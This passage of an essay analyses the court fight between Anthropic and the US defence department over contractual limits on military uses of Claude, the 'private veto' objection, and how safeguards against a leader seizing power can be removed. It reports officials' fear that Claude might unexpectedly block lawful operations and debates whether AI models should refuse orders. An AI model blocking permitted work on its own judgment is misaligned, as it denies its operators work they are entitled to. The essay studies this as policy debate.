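In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official countered that the two categories had large grey areas. The official said the department could not negotiate each use or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception.

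Anthropic's leverage was its ability to refuse to sign, because the restrictions existed only in the contract. The district court found that the company could not see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model already in use.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. The district court suspended the government's measures within three weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit and ruled against most of them on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a chance to respond first, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

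On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

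On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

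### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. It objects that a company should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives. A company with such a veto could also withhold its AI from a government trying to regulate it.

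This objection is strong against a company that could switch off weapons during a war, but weaker against one that turns down a contract and offers to help its customer move to another supplier. The difference shrinks if the customer has no alternative. AFPI's argument also relies on the law to restrain the government. Leaders in Hungary and Venezuela changed the law or took control of the courts that interpreted it, so a supplier that allowed all lawful uses would not have hindered them.

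Whether or not it was legitimate, Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department for long. By October the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, and Sankar said the change had caused no operational problems. If each of four suppliers had a 50 per cent chance of refusing a demand, independently of the others, the chance that all four would refuse would be only about 6 per cent. Having several suppliers protects a country from a company that wants power, but it also makes it easier for a government to get around a company that refuses. If the government has already downloaded an open-weight model, no supplier can block its use by refusing.

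Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic told the district court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they were reinstated. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation.

The refusal may have been more useful as a warning. The public learned that the department would not accept a contractual ban on either use, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot", but such a warning helps only if somebody with more power than a supplier responds in time.

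Congress could require every supplier's military AI to refuse the same short list of orders, much as Cotra wants the law to require AI to obey the law. The government could not escape such a rule by changing suppliers. Elected legislators would have approved the rule, which would answer much of AFPI's objection. The rule would also protect suppliers, who might otherwise fear that training a model to refuse an order could make them a supply chain risk under the appeals court's reading.

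### Safeguards that a ruler can remove

A president with enough support in Congress could repeal that law. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while seizing power, but argues that a leader cannot remove some of them alone, including government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Others would be harder to remove if they worked efficiently and people understood the reasons for them. Even powerful leaders have reason to support such limits before they know who will be in a position to seize power.

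The Anthropic dispute weakens the claim about terms of service. The department could have ignored Anthropic's contract more easily than a restriction built into the model, but it could have replaced the model in either case.

Safeguards can also fail through neglect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten responsible-AI posts by February 2026. The Pentagon's responsible-AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which will make the question of who else can direct autonomous weapons more urgent.

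Making safeguards slow to remove would give opponents time to respond. If they need two years, a rule that the president can cancel overnight gives them no useful warning. The rule would have to stay in force for two years after its repeal, so that they could start responding as soon as it was repealed. But an honest government would also have to keep a bad rule for two years, perhaps during a war. The delay would have to apply to its own repeal too, so that a president could remove it quickly only by openly breaking the law.
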